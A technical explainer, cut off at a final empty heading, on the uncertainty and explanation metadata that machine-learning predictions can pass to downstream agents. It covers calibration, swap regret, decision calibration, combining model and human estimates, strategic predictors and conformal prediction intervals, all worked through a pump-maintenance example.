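# Uncertainty and explanation metadata for machine-learning predictions used by downstream agents

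## What a model can return besides its prediction

Machine-learning models often pass their predictions to a downstream agent, or reader, that acts on them. The reader may be a control program, a scheduling optimiser, an agent built on a large language model, or a person. Along with a prediction, a model can return metadata, meaning anything that helps the reader judge how far to rely on the prediction, such as a probability or a warning that the input is unusual. Work on this metadata comes from the fields of uncertainty quantification, which estimates how wrong a prediction may be, and explainable AI, which tries to describe how a model arrived at it.

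For example, a factory might run a model on sensor readings from its pumps. For one pump, the model returns a 5% chance of failure within 30 days and an estimate of about 40 days of life left. A maintenance agent must decide whether to inspect the pump. Suppose an inspection costs €1,000 and prevents the failure, while an unattended failure costs €10,000. At a 5% chance of failure, waiting has an expected cost of 0.05 × €10,000 = €500, and the two options break even at 10%. Waiting is therefore the agent's best response, the action with the highest expected payoff if the stated probabilities are taken as true. But if pumps like this one actually fail 15% of the time, waiting costs €1,500 on average and is a mistake. The agent cannot tell from the 5% alone whether this is the case.

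### From a bare label to a full record

The least a model can return is a label such as "healthy". An agent can't weigh a label alone against its costs, because someone upstream has already chosen the threshold that turns a probability into a label. A plant where a failure costs 10 gets the same label as a plant where it costs 100.

A confidence score is a number the model returns to indicate how likely its prediction is to be right, as in "healthy, 0.95". Models produce these scores in different ways. For language models, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scores based on the probabilities of the generated text, scores based on agreement among repeated answers, and scores the model states when asked. None of these methods guarantees that predictions with a score of 0.95 are right 95% of the time. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities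 match observed frequencies. Of the pumps to which a calibrated model assigns a 5% chance of failure within the 30 days, 5% fail.

Calibration is a property of many cases together, so the outcome for a single pump can't confirm or refute it. A calibrated score can also be useless. A model that returned the fleet's average failure rate for every pump would be perfectly calibrated (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026, make the general point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*), but it would not help in choosing which pump to open.

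A predictive distribution gives a probability for every possible outcome, here every possible remaining life. Models often return it as a few quantiles, the values below which the outcome falls with a stated probability. For this pump, the 5% quantile might be 30 days, the median 40 and the 95% quantile 55. The original two numbers can both be read from the distribution. An agent can also use it to answer questions the engineers didn't anticipate when they built the model, such as how likely the pump is to fail before a plant shutdown on day 35.

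The outer two quantiles also form a prediction interval of 30 to 55 days, with a nominal (stated) coverage of 90%. Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval contains the true outcome, and the actual share may differ from the nominal one. For categorical outcomes, the counterpart is a prediction set, such as "bearing wear or seal leak". Conformal prediction can use errors on held-out data to turn any model's output into intervals or sets with guaranteed average coverage. The width of the interval shows the agent how far off the 40-day estimate could be. The agent can treat an interval as wide as 5 to 200 days as equivalent to a response of "unknown".

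Readers easily confuse a prediction interval, which covers a single new case, with a confidence interval, which covers an unknown fixed quantity such as an average. The average life of all pumps with these readings might lie between 38 and 42 days, while this one pump could last anywhere from 30 to 55. An agent that took 38 to 42 as the range for the single pump would wrongly rule out a failure in week five. In a worked example from the University of Texas's *Using confidence intervals when prediction intervals are needed*, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 6.6 to 7.6, while the 95% prediction interval for one new value, calculated from the same data, runs from 5.1 to 9.1, about four times as wide. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards a point, but the prediction interval can never become narrower than the scatter of individual cases allows. Weisstein's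 *Prediction Interval* also describes a tolerance interval, which is designed to contain a specified share of a population with a stated confidence and might suit a buyer of spare parts for the whole fleet.

All of these figures depend on the cases the model learned from, and this pump may not resemble them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it now receives. If every training record comes from pumps that move clean water and this pump moves slurry, the model will still return a probability. A flag for unfamiliar input indicates that the other figures are less well supported than usual, though not necessarily wrong.

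Feature attributions describe how the model arrived at its output by giving each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. If the model's average output across the fleet is 2% and its output for the pump is 5%, the 3-point difference might break down into +4 percentage points for vibration, +1 for bearing temperature and −2 for a recent service. The best-known method is SHAP, which builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among contributors. A technician might take the +4 as a reason to start with the source of the vibration, but the number describes the model's calculation, and a model can rely on vibration because it happens to accompany some other fault.

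Finally, a model can return its version and the date of its last calibration check. A reader can then tell whether the evidence for the 5% predates a change such as the switch to a new seal supplier in June. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language-model agents call tools that estimate the remaining life of engines, bearings and batteries, includes a version of this. One of its battery predictors carries a fingerprint, a code computed from its training data, labels, features and settings, so that an out-of-date copy can be detected. The benchmark also exposes two variants of the same forecasting model as separate tools, so that their results don't get mixed unnoticed.

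### Noise in the world, ignorance in the model

A model may predict a 5% chance that a pump will fail for two reasons. Pumps in this state may fail at that rate because of small flaws in the metal that no sensor records, or the model may have too little data to separate good pumps from bad ones, so that 5% is a compromise. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the second epistemic, from the Greek for knowledge. In the traditional view, which Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) describe and then criticize in *Position*, only epistemic uncertainty can be reduced.

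The distinction affects how much a further test is worth to the maintenance agent. Suppose the plant trains ten copies of the model from different random starting points (an ensemble) and treats each copy as equally likely to be right. In one case all ten return 5%. In another, nine return 1% and one returns 41%, which also averages 5%. An agent that must decide without more information should wait in both cases. Now suppose a quick test can reveal which copy is right. When the copies disagree, the agent can inspect only if the test shows that the 41% copy is right, which lowers its expected cost from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. The test is therefore worth up to 0.31. When all ten return 5%, the test is worth nothing because its result can't change the agent's decision.

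The standard formula for the split, which Lin and colleagues also give, uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability:

H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ)

Y is the outcome and θ stands for the candidate models. The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the candidates' individual predictions, which counts as noise. The second is the mutual information, which measures how much learning the right candidate would reveal about the outcome. It counts as ignorance. For the ensemble with one dissenting model, the values are about 0.29 = 0.17 + 0.12 bits. For the ensemble in full agreement, the second term is zero.

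The boundary is less firm than the formula suggests because it depends on the choice of model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict its toss better than chance, even though a coin toss is the usual example of pure chance. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, says that extra measurements have the same effect in practice. If the pumps had a sensor for metal particles in the oil, for example, some of what used to be noise would become predictable.

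Kirchhof and colleagues strengthen the objection with an example in which definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. They imagine a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two candidate models, one giving the event a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among plausible models, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of plausible models, it is close to zero, since only two remain. If it means distance from the training data, which is what a flag for unfamiliar input usually measures, it depends on how many similar cases the training set holds. A reader therefore can't use an "epistemic score" of 0.3 without knowing which definition produced it.

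More data does not always reduce a model's ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction, adapted here to pumps. Suppose all the training records come from water pumps, and the new pump carries slurry. Whether slurry ruins this type of seal is a yes-or-no fact, and water-pump records provide no evidence about it. The formula above classes the whole uncertainty, one bit, as ignorance, and it stays at one bit however many water-pump records arrive. Observing one slurry pump removes it. Young concludes that the textbooks' two categories should be three: noise, ignorance that more of the same data removes, and ignorance that only data from elsewhere removes.

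The proof covers mixed data too. If slurry pumps make up one record in a thousand, a hundred new records barely reduce the ignorance about them, and the plant would do better to deliberately inspect a slurry pump. Young also shows that disagreement within an ensemble, which is commonly used to measure ignorance, can fall to zero under some training procedures while the ignorance remains. The ten copies in the example above might all predict 5% despite their ignorance about slurry.

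### Rules, optimisers, language models and people

Whether a record is useful depends on what its reader does with it. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts uncertainty signals partly by how they are used, and each use has different requirements. A score for ranking pumps by how much attention they need only has to put them in the right order. An automatic cut-off needs a score whose values keep the same meaning from month to month. A warning on a screen has to be faithful and easy to interpret, and an auditor cares most about what the score covers and where it came from.

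A fixed rule, such as "inspect whenever the probability reaches 10%", uses the probability exactly as its programmer intended and ignores any other output, such as a flag for unfamiliar input, unless the programmer wrote a branch for it. If a model update starts returning percentages instead of fractions, a 5% probability arrives as 5, which is above the rule's threshold of 0.1, and the rule orders an inspection of nearly every pump.

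An optimiser works with many predictions at once, for instance to assign a crew that can open 15 pumps a week in a plant with 200. It can make good use of a full distribution if its interface accepts one. In *PHMForge*, the tool that picks the cheapest maintenance schedule accepts one estimate of remaining life, the cost of preventive work, the cost of a failure and a safety margin. A caller with an interval has to account for it in the margin. A risk-assessment tool on the same server accepts probability only as a whole number from 1 to 10, so the caller must round anything finer.

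A language-model agent receives the number as text. The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Its specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026) allows a tool to return structured data but recommends that the tool repeat the data as plain text. Most client programs also show the model the text, according to the documentation of Datalayer, which offers such tools for data-science notebooks. The 5% then becomes a few characters in a longer document. In an industrial setting, that document may also contain a sensor summary, an alarm, a maintenance record, a page of a manual or a technician's note (Kim, *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, 2026).

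The language model may weigh the 5% against the technician's note, copy it into its answer, or ignore it, and no code determines which. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave agents a prediction tool that offered a label with its confidence and, through a separate call, a warning score for cases where the label was likely to be wrong. Many agents finished without requesting the warning. Language models are also less repeatable than rules, and can answer the same prompt differently. To separate this variation from the influence of the outside diagnosis, Kim sends every prompt twice unchanged before adding the diagnosis.

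A person can do things that none of the software can, such as walk over to the pump, smell hot oil, or remember that a colleague replaced the seal last week. But people also have limited time, may treat 5% as "no", and often have to justify their decisions to others, so for them the way a prediction is displayed matters as much as the number itself.

### How to tell whether metadata is true and useful

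Four kinds of evidence bear on what a model should return. One is mathematical proof, which shows what must follow from a property such as calibration or from a rule such as the Shapley value. Proofs about calibrated probabilities often concern swap regret, the payoff an agent could have gained by consistently replacing one of its actions with another. A proof holds for every pump and plant that meets its assumptions, but it can't show whether a particular plant meets them.

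Analysts can use data held out from training to check whether a model's stated probabilities and coverage match the observed frequencies. They often summarize the result as the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, usually computed by grouping cases into bins. A good result applies to the pumps in the sample, and next year's pumps may differ.

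Proofs and held-out data don't show how a reader will behave. Kim distinguishes source quality, the accuracy of each source on its own, from integration quality, the accuracy of the procedure that combines the sources into a decision. To study integration quality, researchers run controlled experiments in which they show language-model agents or people the same prediction with and without an interval, an explanation or a warning, and compare the decisions. These experiments can isolate the effect of one piece of metadata, though usually on simplified tasks with small stakes. Records of systems in use cover real stakes and long periods but seldom include a comparison group, so it is hard to tell what would have happened if the model had returned something else.

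## What calibrated probabilities guarantee to a decision maker

The mathematical case for returning a calibrated probability goes back to a theorem that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1997. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, state it compactly: predictions are calibrated if and only if no agent that best-responds to them has swap regret, whatever its actions and payoffs. Let p be the stated probability, y the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for none), a(p) the agent's best response and U its payoff. Calibration requires

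E[y | p] = p

and the agent's swap regret is

max over σ of E[U(σ(a(p)), y) − U(a(p), y)]

where σ is any rule that replaces actions with other actions, such as "inspect every pump that the agent would leave alone".

Miscalibrated predictions can cost the maintenance agent money. It has an inspection threshold of 10% predicted failure probability, and an inspection costs €1,000 while a failure costs €10,000. If the model predicts a 5% failure probability for 100 pumps but 15% of them fail, the agent doesn't inspect them and the failures cost €150,000. Inspecting them would have cost €100,000, so the agent's swap regret is €500 per pump.

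If the model is calibrated, the agent can't lower its costs by swapping one action for another. Pumps with a stated failure probability of 5% fail at a rate of 5%, so waiting, which the agent chose because it is cheapest at 5%, is the cheapest action for that group. The same holds for every other stated probability.

The converse does not hold for every agent, because one with few actions can have no swap regret despite miscalibrated probabilities. If we add 300 pumps that the model correctly puts at 1%, the agent waits on 400 pumps and pays 180. Inspecting them all would cost 400, so replacing "wait" with "inspect" would no longer save money, even though the 5% is as wrong as before. The converse does hold for an agent that names a probability a and receives a penalty of (a − y)². Its best response to a stated probability p is to name p. If the cases in that group actually fail at rate q,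 naming q instead would reduce the average penalty by (p − q)² per case, so any miscalibrated group gives this agent swap regret.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) measures calibration error as the most that any agent with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain from replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency. This equals the largest swap regret of any such agent, and it lies between ECE² and 2 × ECE. With an ECE of 0.1, no agent loses more than 0.2 of its payoff range, and the worst-affected agent loses at least 0.01. A particular agent may lose nothing. For example, if pumps given a 5% chance of failure fail 8% of the time, an agent that acts only above 10% is still right to wait. No one can estimate this measure reliably from a finite sample.

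The theorem also assumes that the forecast doesn't change the outcome. If a plant inspects every pump with a predicted failure probability above 10%, it never learns how many of those pumps would have failed without inspection, so it can use its own records to check calibration only for predictions of 10% or lower.

### Readers whose costs the modeller does not know

Decision makers with different costs can use the same calibrated probability because each applies its own threshold, the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of a failure. If the predicted probability of failure is 5%, a plant waits if a failure costs 10 times as much as an inspection and inspects if it costs 100 times as much. The modeller doesn't need to know a plant's costs or build a new model when they change.

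A good accuracy score does not carry the same guarantee. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) construct a case in which the forecaster with the better Brier score harms an agent with a threshold of 0.1. The same can happen with pumps. Suppose that half of a group of worn pumps will fail, and that an inspection costs 1 and a failure costs 10. A model returns only 0% or 100%, and is right for 80% of the pumps that fail and 80% of those that don't. Its Brier score is 0.2, against 0.25 for a model that returns 50% every time. An agent that trusts the first model inspects half the pumps and waits on the other half, a fifth of which fail. It pays 0.5 per pump for inspections and 1 for failures, a total of 1.5. With a constant 50% it would inspect every pump and pay 1. Kleinberg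 and colleagues prove that no single bounded scoring rule avoids this problem.

### Cheaper substitutes for full calibration

Full calibration requires much more data when there are many possible outcomes. A model that gives the chance of failure in steps of 10% has 11 possible outputs. A model that divides probability among seven conditions (six faults and "healthy") in the same steps has 8,008, and a full check needs enough pumps for every output the model uses. Because the data requirement generally grows exponentially with the number of classes, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) proposed decision calibration in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*.

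Their condition covers only agents that choose among at most K actions. For every such agent and each action, the average predicted probabilities must match the observed frequencies across the cases where the agent would take that action. A covered agent then can't lower its average loss by acting as if it had another covered agent's loss function, and the average loss it computes from the predictions in advance equals the average loss it will incur. A plant can budget on that figure months before it knows which pumps failed. The data needed to check or meet the condition grows only polynomially in K and the number of classes.

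Decision calibration does not guarantee that each stated probability is accurate within a group of cases that lead an agent to the same action. Suppose 100 pumps with a stated failure probability of 2% fail at 6%, and 100 with a stated 8% fail at 4%. An agent with a threshold of 10% waits on all 200. The average stated probability and the actual failure rate are both 5%, so the agent's budget is correct. A plant with a threshold of 5% would wait on the first group and act on the second, which is the wrong choice for both. A provider therefore has to state which agents its guarantee covers.

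The weaker calibration checks in common use cover very few decision tasks. Zhao and colleagues show that calibrating only the confidence in the top label is equivalent to decision calibration for one kind of task, where the agent either accepts the label or answers "I don't know" at a fixed loss, and every wrong label incurs the same loss. Passing this check therefore does not guarantee decision calibration for a plant that acts on a prediction of "healthy, 0.95" when a missed failure costs ten times as much as a needless inspection.

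Zhao and colleagues took a classifier that was right about 90% of the time on skin-lesion images with seven diagnoses, and imagined a hospital using it to decide whether to treat. The hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than the loss predicted from the classifier's probabilities. After recalibration the two nearly matched. Over 500 randomly drawn loss functions with three actions, the gap shrank within about five rounds of correction, though the decisions improved only slightly. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the benefit was smaller and the method overfitted more easily, even with 40,000 images to recalibrate on. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) also shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient in the case of two actions, and Zhao and colleagues use an approximation that they can optimize with gradient descent.

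Another line of work keeps the guarantee for every agent and looks for faster learning. A forecaster issues forecasts one at a time and sees each outcome, with no assumption about how the outcomes arise, so an adversary may even choose them. In this setting, no algorithm can keep the total calibration error after T forecasts below the order of T^0.528, whereas a single agent that learns for itself can hold its total regret to about √T. Kleinberg and colleagues achieve √T regret for all agents at once with a weaker condition, U-calibration. It guarantees that no agent would have done better by knowing only the overall failure rate and always taking the best single action for that rate.

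That is a weak guarantee. In an example from Hu and Wu, an event is forecast at 25% in half the cases, where it never occurs, and at 75% in the other half, where it always occurs. These forecasts have zero U-calibration error. Given such forecasts for the pumps, the maintenance agent would inspect every pump at a cost of 1 each, just as it would if it knew only the overall rate of 50%. Correcting the forecasts to 0% and 100% would halve that cost.

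Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, recover the stronger guarantee of no swap regret. An agent's action changes only at its thresholds, so the stated probabilities that lead to any one action form an interval. Controlling the average error over every interval is therefore enough, and it is easier than controlling it at each stated value. For yes-or-no outcomes, this limits total regret to the order of √T times the agent's number of actions. Hu and Wu remove the dependence on the number of actions.

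An example adapted from theirs shows why this is easier to achieve than calibration. Take 10,000 forecasts spread evenly over 100 stated values, each value off by 0.1. The ECE is 0.1. But an agent with a threshold of 0.5 errs only on values within 0.1 of the threshold, about a fifth of them, where its choice matters little. Its loss is at most about 0.04, and this loss shrinks faster than the ECE as the number of forecasts grows.

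With several outcomes to forecast at once, the regions become complicated shapes and the guarantee weakens. For more than two dimensions, Roth and Shi need to know the largest number of actions any agent has, and they assume that agents respond smoothly, choosing at random with better actions more likely. In *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026), Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues drop the smoothness assumption and reach the √T rate for agents that best-respond, but the computation takes much longer. They also find that regret probably has to grow with the number of actions once there is more than one dimension, since a bound without that growth would settle hard open questions about ECE. All this work assumes that the forecaster sees each outcome before issuing the next forecast, but a plant that predicts failures 30 days ahead waits a month for each outcome.

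### What a calibrated model can leave out

None of these guarantees measures how informative a model's predictions are. A model that returns the fleet's average for every pump meets them all, as does a calibrated model that picks out the worst pumps. The agent has no swap regret with either model, because swap regret compares only different ways of using the same predictions. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues require that recalibration not increase a model's squared error. They also warn that the provider's guarantee to a clinic applies across its many patients, and that the clinic can't offer the same guarantee to any one of them.

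### Readers with information of their own

Calibration guarantees that among all cases given the same predicted probability, the event occurs at that rate. This guarantee doesn't cover decisions that combine the prediction with other information, such as what a technician hears when listening to a pump.

The simplest mistake is double counting. Suppose 2% of the fleet fails, the model returns 8% because of a vibration reading, and the technician, who heard the same vibration, also arrives at 8%. If the technician treats the two estimates as independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives 27%, and the technician orders an inspection. But both estimates rest on the same vibration, so the chance of failure is still 8%, and waiting is cheaper than inspecting.

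More careful-looking rules fail too. Suppose a model and a technician each estimate the probability of failure for 90 pumps. Both give 80% for 50 of the pumps, and all 50 fail. For another 20, the model gives 80% and the technician 30%, and 6 fail. For the last 20, the probabilities are reversed, and again 6 fail. Each party is calibrated, because 56 of the 70 pumps it puts at 80% fail, as do 6 of the 20 it puts at 30%. If each predicts failure when its probability is above 50%, each is right for 70 of the 90 pumps. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55% for the disputed pumps, so the combined prediction is failure for all 90. That is right for only 62 pumps, fewer than either party gets right alone. Deferring to whoever is more confident gives the same result.

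Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this trap is general. If a fixed rule for turning several calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no call is never less accurate than the least accurate party, it must in effect always follow the same party, except where another party is completely certain, and 95% confidence is not enough. The example illustrates why, since the model's 80% is really 30% among the pumps that the technician puts at 30%. The theorem concerns accuracy, with all errors equally bad, and rules fixed in advance. Combination can succeed when the parties' errors are independent, or when someone has records of both parties' predictions and the outcomes and learns from them when to trust each party.

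Such records also let a model adapt to its reader. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) considers a person who has their own confidence and also sees the model's. If the two are aligned, a policy in which higher confidence never makes the person less likely to act can be optimal. The paper achieves this alignment through multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall.

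Alternatively, the two parties can exchange estimates. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two ideal reasoners have the same prior beliefs and their estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces ideal reasoning with a condition that ordinary algorithms can meet. The model and the person take turns stating a probability, and each statement must be calibrated given both its own value and the other party's last statement. In the example above, the model would answer a technician's 30% with 30%. If both parties meet the condition, they settle on "no failure" for the 40 disputed pumps and are right about 78 of the 90.

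The protocol works with any starting model, and the final predictions have a lower squared error than either party's first ones. The parties need at most 1,000 rounds to agree within 0.1 on 90% of cases. If they exchange only recommended actions, and agreement means that each finds the other's action within 0.1 of its own best, the bound is 100 rounds. These are worst cases, and real conversations may settle much sooner. The proof also requires the person to satisfy the calibration condition, and nobody can ensure that a technician will.

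Agreement also does not mean that the parties have pooled what they know. Suppose a pump fails exactly when its inlet and outlet valves are in different positions, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. The model sees one valve and the technician sees the other. Both forecast a 50% chance of failure, so they agree immediately, even though they could have determined the answer by combining their observations. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses the same structure with two bits, then gives a condition that excludes it: whenever the pooled data allow a better forecast than always predicting the average outcome, at least one party's own data must also allow some improvement. Under that condition, the paper's protocol matches the best model in a chosen class on the pooled data, such as the best linear model, without either party revealing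 its data. Whether the condition holds for a given plant is an empirical question, and interacting faults like the valves are the kind of case where it fails.

### Predictors with interests of their own

The company that supplies a prediction may gain from what the reader does with it. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender commits in advance to a way of disclosing information and the receiver responds rationally. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that fully calibrated predictors correspond to the disclosure schemes in that theory. A calibrated supplier can still choose how to group cases, though it can't misstate a group's failure rate.

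Suppose a service company earns a fee of 1 for each inspection, and its sensors reveal exactly which 20 of a plant's 1,000 pumps will fail. If its model returned 100% for those 20 and 0% for the others, the plant would pay 20 for inspections. Instead, the company mixes the 20 with 180 healthy pumps and returns 10% for all 200 and 0% for the remaining 800. These probabilities are calibrated, but an agent that inspects whenever the probability reaches 10% now inspects 200 pumps and pays 200. Without a model, the agent would have inspected no pumps and paid the same 200 for the 20 failures. The company therefore collects in extra fees the entire 180 that its sensors could have saved the plant.

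A company that wants many inspections can't cause more than 200 while its model stays calibrated, because any group the agent inspects must fail at a rate of at least 10% and there are only 20 failures. The agent is never worse off than it would be without the model, because acting on a calibrated forecast does at least as well as always taking the same action. A company that instead wanted few inspections could stay calibrated by returning 2% for every pump, and the agent would inspect none.

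This floor disappears if even a small calibration error is allowed. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) derives the best predictor for a self-interested supplier that must keep its ECE within a limit. With a limit of 0.01, the service company can predict a 10% chance of failure for 300 pumps when only 6.7% of them fail. The plant then pays 300, which is worse than ignoring the model, though an ECE of 0.01 would look excellent in a report. The paper shows that if the supplier's payoff depends only on how the reader responds, its best predictor overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and is exact in between. Neural networks often show the same pattern when the supplier has no such motive, so a supplier's intentions cannot be inferred from the pattern alone.

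Tang and colleagues relax the assumption that the supplier and its readers both know the underlying probabilities exactly. Their supplier learns from past data, and its predictions need only be decision-calibrated for its readers. With a single reader, it does as well as a supplier that knows the true distribution but is restricted to the same class of predictors. Their examples are benign. An agency's crop forecasts nudge farmers towards a more varied harvest, and a utility's warnings of grid stress encourage people to save electricity.

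The service company's first model, which gave 200 pumps a 10% chance of failure, would pass a check of overall calibration. A plant with its own vibration readings could check further by splitting those pumps into high and low vibration and comparing the groups' failure rates, provided it left some of the pumps uninspected. If nearly all the failures are in one group, the supplier could have reported different risks for the two groups instead of 10% for every pump.

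## What prediction intervals and sets guarantee

Conformal prediction needs much less data than full calibration. A few dozen held-out cases are enough, even if the model is badly calibrated. But the coverage guarantee holds only on average over many predictions, and it doesn't specify how an agent should act on an interval or set.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, uses cases that the engineers kept out of training. Suppose a plant has 99 such pumps and knows how long each one lasted, and the target is 90% coverage, which means an error rate α of 0.1. The procedure, as given by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, has four steps:

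1. Fit the model on other pumps and then leave it unchanged.
2. For each of the 99 held-out pumps, compute the absolute error, the number of days between the predicted and the actual remaining life.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of held-out pumps. Here that is 0.9 × 100 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest error is 14 days.
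4. For a new pump, return the prediction plus or minus that error. A prediction of 40 days becomes an interval of 26 to 54 days.

The new pump will have an error too. If it is the same sort of case as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. In 90 of those 100 places the error is no larger than 14 days, and the interval contains the true life. In symbols, with X for the pump's readings, Y for its remaining life and C(X) for the interval:

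P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

This argument holds however good or bad the model is. A model that predicted the fleet's average life for every pump would also reach 90% coverage, but its 90th smallest error might be 60 days. The number of held-out pumps matters only when there are too few for the coverage target. With eight, a 90% target requires the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the procedure returns an unlimited interval. A 90% target needs at least 9 held-out pumps, a 95% target 19 and a 99% target 99.

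The ranking argument assumes that the held-out pumps and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Pumps that the engineers draw at random from one fleet meet this condition. It fails if the plant switches to a new seal supplier after calibration, or if the engineers calibrate on the whole fleet but the agent requests predictions only for pumps that already sound wrong. In both cases the model still returns "90%" intervals with no sign that the guarantee no longer applies, so someone has to keep comparing intervals with outcomes.

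The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. A different 99 pumps would have given a different error in step 3, perhaps 13 days or 16, and so a different coverage on future pumps. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the true coverage for one calibration set follows a Beta distribution with variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For 99 pumps and a 90% target, the standard deviation is √(0.09/101), or about 3 percentage points. Roughly two-thirds of calibration sets give a true coverage between 87% and 93%, and nearly half give less than 90%. With 999 pumps, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. An engineer who wants protection against an unlucky draw can take the 94th smallest error in step 3 instead of the 90th, which reduces the chance that true coverage is below 90% to about 6%. These figures require independent draws, a stronger assumption than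 exchangeability.

### Why no method can promise coverage for every pump

Intervals with 90% average coverage can have far lower coverage for some pumps. If 90% of a fleet moves clean water and 10% moves slurry, intervals that cover 94% of the water pumps and 54% of the slurry pumps have 90% coverage overall. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients and wrong for every patient under 25.

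A guarantee of 90% coverage among pumps with exactly the readings the maintenance agent has received would be more useful to it. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can usefully guarantee this when readings vary continuously and no assumptions are made about the data. Any method that guaranteed this coverage would return intervals of infinite expected length for almost every pump.

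The proof compares the real fleet with a slightly altered one, which is identical except that one pump in a billion has a vibration reading of exactly 4.2718 mm/s and lasts 3,000 days. Readings vary continuously, so an ordinary pump has no chance of showing exactly this value, and every pump in the altered fleet that does show it lasts 3,000 days. For the altered fleet, a method that guarantees 90% coverage at every reading must therefore include 3,000 days in its interval for 4.2718 mm/s at least 90% of the time. But a sample of 99 held-out pumps from that fleet has only about a one in ten million chance of containing one of the altered pumps. Otherwise it looks just like a sample from the real fleet, so the method must include 3,000 days for the real fleet almost as often. The same argument applies to any other number of days. It holds even if the real data are well behaved, because a method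 that makes no assumptions must also keep its guarantee for the altered fleet.

Barber and colleagues examine a compromise that requires 90% coverage only in groups that make up at least a tenth of the fleet. A crude way to achieve this is to return 99% intervals for every pump. If those intervals miss 1% of pumps, and every miss falls in the same tenth of the fleet, that tenth still has 90% coverage. Barber and colleagues prove that if the guarantee must hold for every possible group that large, essentially no method can do better. However, 99% intervals are often too wide to be useful.

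### What group-wise calibration and quantile regression recover

The obstacle disappears when the engineers name the groups in advance and carry out step 3 separately for each one. Suppose the 90th smallest of 99 water-pump errors is 12 days, and the 18th smallest of 19 slurry-pump errors is 35. A prediction of 40 days becomes 28 to 52 for a water pump and 5 to 75 for a slurry pump, and each group has 90% coverage on average. Coverage is less consistent for the smaller group. With 19 pumps, the true coverage varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. Groups may also overlap, as slurry pumps and pumps over ten years old do. Barber and colleagues then give each pump the widest of its groups' intervals, and they show that these intervals stay informative as long as the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data. Stronger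 guarantees need stronger assumptions. For example, *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) describes a method that assumes the errors come from a mixture of distributions.

For yes-or-no outcomes, engineers can calibrate separately for each actual outcome. If 4% of pumps fail, a model that returns the set "keeps running" for every pump has 96% coverage but misses every failure. Calibrating separately on the pumps that failed prevents this, because 95% of failing pumps must then receive a set that includes failure. Calibrating at 95% requires at least 19 held-out failures, which may take a well-run plant years to collect.

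The engineers can also improve on the average by ranking something other than absolute error, which gives every pump the same margin of 14 days whether its readings are steady or erratic. The coverage guarantee holds for any score they fix before seeing the calibration data, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in practice.

Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in 2019, starts from a model that already predicts a range, such as 5% and 95% quantiles of 30 and 55 days. The score is the number of days between a pump's true life and the nearer end of its range, and it is negative if the true life falls inside the range. With a range of 30 to 55 days, a pump that lasts 60 days scores 5 and one that lasts 45 days scores −10. If the 90th smallest of the 99 scores is 3, the engineers widen every range by three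 days at each end, so 30 to 55 becomes 27 to 58. If it is −2, the model's ranges were too wide, and the engineers narrow them by two days at each end.

A steady pump can now get a range of 37 to 44 days and an erratic one 15 to 90 days, while average coverage stays at 90%. How close coverage comes to 90% for each kind of pump depends on how accurate the model's quantiles are. If the training data included no slurry pumps, the ranges for those pumps may be too narrow even after the three-day correction.

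### Choosing an action from a set

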